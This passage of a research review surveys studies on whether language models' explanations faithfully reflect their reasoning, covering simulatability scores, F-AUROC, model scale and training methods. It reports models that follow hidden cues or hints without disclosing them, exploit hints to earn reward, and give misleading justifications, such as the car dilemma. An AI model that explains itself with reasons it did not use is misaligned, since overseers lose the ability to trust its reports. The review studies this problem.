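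Asking models to disclose more didn't reliably help. An instruction to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between message and tool on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without disclosing it.

### Predicting a model's other verdicts

Cue tests may stop working as models improve, because they can't measure anything if the model ignores the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid this by measuring counterfactual simulatability in four steps:

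1. A model gives a verdict on a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it.
2. The researchers find a similar case in the same dataset, usually one that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Another model predicts the first model's verdict on the similar case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the actual verdict.

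The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

score = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 79% with them, the score is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five other models made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with scores from 0.11 to 0.365. The highest score means that the explanations removed about a third of the wrong predictions.

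Any sensible account of heart disease might help an observer, regardless of which model wrote it. To check this, the researchers also used explanations by other models that had given the same verdict. A model's own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that the explanations contain some information specific to the model that wrote them.

Explanations can also mislead. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors who read it wrongly predict the model's answer to a similar case. The rate of highly misleading explanations was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped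 the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Highly misleading explanations were not generally concentrated on sensitive characteristics. For income predictions, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changing sex, race or age made no clear difference. Matton and colleagues found large effects of race and gender that explanations did not mention, but on questions about social bias. Models may be less likely to avoid mentioning sex or race when they predict incomes from census data.

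### Model size and explanation length

Larger models explain themselves more faithfully in some studies but not in others. The broadest study is *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, in which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models from 13 families on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. As in their earlier work, they inserted adjectives and adverbs, but this time they kept only the most natural 5% of insertions and evaluated 20,000 per dataset.

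They found that their earlier correlational test favours short explanations because few insertions change the verdict. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's verdict. Suppose 20 of 1,000 insertions change a model's verdict, and the model writes both concise and comprehensive explanations. The last column of the table shows the correlation between whether an insertion changes the verdict and whether it appears in the explanation.

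| Explanations | Influential insertions mentioned | Other insertions mentioned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10 of 20 (50%) | 98 of 980 (10%) | 0.18 |
| Comprehensive | 16 of 20 (80%) | 392 of 980 (40%) | 0.11 |

In both rows, influential insertions are 40 percentage points more likely than the others to appear in the explanation. The comprehensive explanations get a lower correlation because they include so many words that had no effect.

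Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a measure called F-AUROC. They ask each model for explanations of several lengths, plot the two percentages for each length, and calculate the area under the line joining the points. The area is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if they match it perfectly. The two rows above would give the model a single score of 0.76. The measure doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it also works on commercial models.

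Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the task. But even large models left decisive words out of their explanations. In one e-SNLI pair, a man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the second sentence places him outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B was almost certain that the pair was neutral. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model gave entailment a probability of 94% and explained only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors.

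*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports an even steeper trend, with faithfulness rising 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Its models explain a verdict by editing the input in a way that should reverse it, and the explanation counts as faithful if the model's verdict does change. But a model can pass this test by being good at the task. A model that can write an edit that changes the correct label, and then label the edited text correctly, will change its verdict even if it has no access to how it reached the first one.

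Other results on model size are less clear. Mayne and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with size for Qwen 3 and tended to rise for Gemma 3, but saw no trend among commercial models. In Young's cue test, size accounted for only 7% of the variation between models. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly and that size stops mattering above a modest level of capability. This fits most of the evidence, since Siegel and colleagues' sample included models as small as 500 million parameters and some that could barely answer in the right format.

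Siegel and colleagues also warn against extending their trend to cases where the real reason for a model's answer is a bias or a forbidden shortcut. On commonsense tasks, an accurate model mostly reaches its answers for reasons people would accept, so training it to give convincing explanations may also make those explanations more faithful. Those two goals conflict when the real reason is one people would reject.

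### An outside reference for the evidence

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compares a language model's explanations with the words that a much simpler linear classifier relies on. A linear classifier adds up a weight for every word in the text, so its weights show which words support a label and which contradict it. Patil trained such classifiers to sort Wikipedia descriptions by type of entity, sort news articles by topic, and label film reviews as positive or negative. He then took up to five supporting and five contradicting words from each text and checked whether DeepSeek-R1's explanation of its own verdict mentioned them.

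The table gives the average percentage of these words that the explanations mentioned, first when DeepSeek-R1's verdict was right and then when it was wrong.

| Dataset | Supporting words | Contradicting words |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia descriptions | 52 / 30 | 12 / 21 |
| News articles | 53 / 47 | 15 / 25 |
| Film reviews | 28 / 21 | 13 / 20 |

Explanations of correct verdicts mentioned more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones on every dataset, and a second type of linear classifier showed the same pattern. Patil concludes that explanations reflect predictive evidence in the text and are not purely invented afterwards.

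The pattern may partly follow from the definitions. As the experiments are described, words count as supporting or contradicting the linear classifier's label, not DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose the linear classifier correctly labels an article "business" and DeepSeek-R1 labels it "sports". An explanation that faithfully names the sports words behind the wrong verdict would score high on contradicting words. The asymmetry would appear even if DeepSeek-R1 explained its right and wrong verdicts equally well.

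Removing the supporting words from the news articles also had little effect on DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 85.4% when Patil removed random words. Patil accepts that the measure compares explanations with outside evidence and doesn't directly test faithfulness. It is closer to a measure of plausibility that uses a classifier's highlights instead of human ones.

### Explanations as worked examples

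Models may also learn more from faithful explanations. Dhaini and colleagues tested this in August 2026 using in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. They gave four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, six worked examples of each task. Some prompts had no explanations, and others had explanations written by the model itself, another model or people. The table gives the average accuracy as a percentage.

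| Task | No explanations | Model's own | GPT-4o-mini's | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 79.1 | 75.3 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 72.4 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 72.6 |
| Detecting sarcasm | 58.7 | 55.6 | 80.1 | – |
| Boolean expressions | 67.1 | 87.7 | 90.0 | – |
| Judging causes | 61.9 | 65.0 | 65.0 | – |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 72.4 | 69.0 | 76.8 | – |

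The models' own explanations lowered accuracy on four of the six tasks. The researchers then tried to raise accuracy by selecting the most faithful explanations, using two measures. The first averages three checks, such as whether the model labels a text insufficient after its keywords are removed. The second rewrites an explanation to support a different answer and puts the new version in the prompt. If the model switches to that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

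Selecting the most faithful explanations by either measure raised accuracy by about one percentage point over random selection. Selecting the least faithful lowered it by 3.5 points with the first measure and 4.1 with the second. But the 4.1-point drop comes from mathematics, where accuracy fell by 38 points. On the other five tasks, selecting the least faithful explanations by the second measure raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 1.1 for the most faithful.

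The two measures gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations. That figure exaggerates the conflict, because Dhaini and colleagues set the first measure to accept only the top quarter. If the second accepted three-quarters, the two would disagree on at least half of the explanations even if they ranked them all in the same order.

A deeper problem is that all the examples used questions the model had originally got wrong. The researchers gave the model the right answer and had it explain that, so the explanations justified answers the model hadn't reached by itself. The results therefore show little about whether faithful accounts of a model's own verdicts make good examples.

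### Training models to explain themselves

Most reasoning models are already trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found this training made models somewhat more likely to acknowledge hints, but the improvement levelled off. When a model learned to exploit hints to earn rewards, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

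Other methods try to improve explanations directly. Sun's thesis includes two that use highlights to guide free text: G-TEx, by Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), and CLUE, which explains why a fact-checking model is uncertain. Highlights are a sensible guide because they come from measurements of the model, but they can omit the source of an answer, and the text will then omit it too. A generator that receives a list of influential words also has an advantage on the counterfactual test, even if it explains their role incorrectly.

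Wang and Atanasova (2025) use self-critique, in which a model reviews and revises its explanations. Zhao and Daumé (2025) and Admoni and colleagues use preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two explanations. Both methods need a criterion for which explanation is better. If that criterion is a consistency test, a higher score on the same test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the model may have learned only to pass it.

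Training and test can be similar, as *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) shows. The researchers trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on three styles of explanation: listing the most important word in the input, blacking that word out, or editing the input so that the verdict would change. To create the training examples, they masked each word in turn and found the one whose masking lowered the model's confidence most. To test an explanation, they changed the input as it indicated and checked whether the verdict changed.

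The table gives the percentage of the larger model's explanations that passed, before and after training.

| Style | Sentiment of tweets | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Black it out | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Edit the input | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Across both models, scores rose in 15 of 18 cases after training on explanations. Training on the correct labels instead brought little or no improvement in most cases, so extra practice at the task doesn't explain the gains. The low scores for listing a word are also better than they look, because even the words the researchers had chosen by measurement changed the larger model's verdict for only about 30% of tweets. A score of 25.5% is therefore close to the most that a single word could achieve.

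Some of the gains may come from less stable verdicts rather than better explanations. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in classification accuracy, but their figures show that the larger model's accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7% after it learned to list words. A classifier with less stable verdicts may change them more often whichever word is removed, which would raise the score. This can't explain the gain on tweets, where accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.8%.

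Training also carried over to cases the model hadn't practised. After learning to list words for tweets, the larger model scored 7.2 percentage points higher on sentence pairs and 4.4 higher on news topics. It also got better at blacking out words and editing tweets. Training in the other two styles mostly didn't carry over to new tasks.

This is some evidence that the model learned to report which words affect its verdicts. It may instead have learned which words would affect almost any classifier, such as "hate" in a tweet or "Google" in a news story. Mayne and colleagues' comparison could distinguish these, because only the first would make the trained model better at explaining its own verdicts than another model's. None of the three explanation styles is free text, so the training didn't teach the models to describe how a word led to a verdict.

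It is fairer to judge a training method by a test it doesn't target. *CRoS* (2026) uses scrambled chains of thought to measure whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning, rewards the model when it does, and then tests whether the model mentions planted hints. In several of the paper's examples, a model trained with an older reward adopts a hinted answer and justifies it on other grounds, while the model trained with *CRoS* mentions the hint. Chosen examples can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that the training also improves reporting that it doesn't directly reward. Both models had answered these questions correctly without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it, so mentioning the hint did not stop the *CRoS* model from following it.
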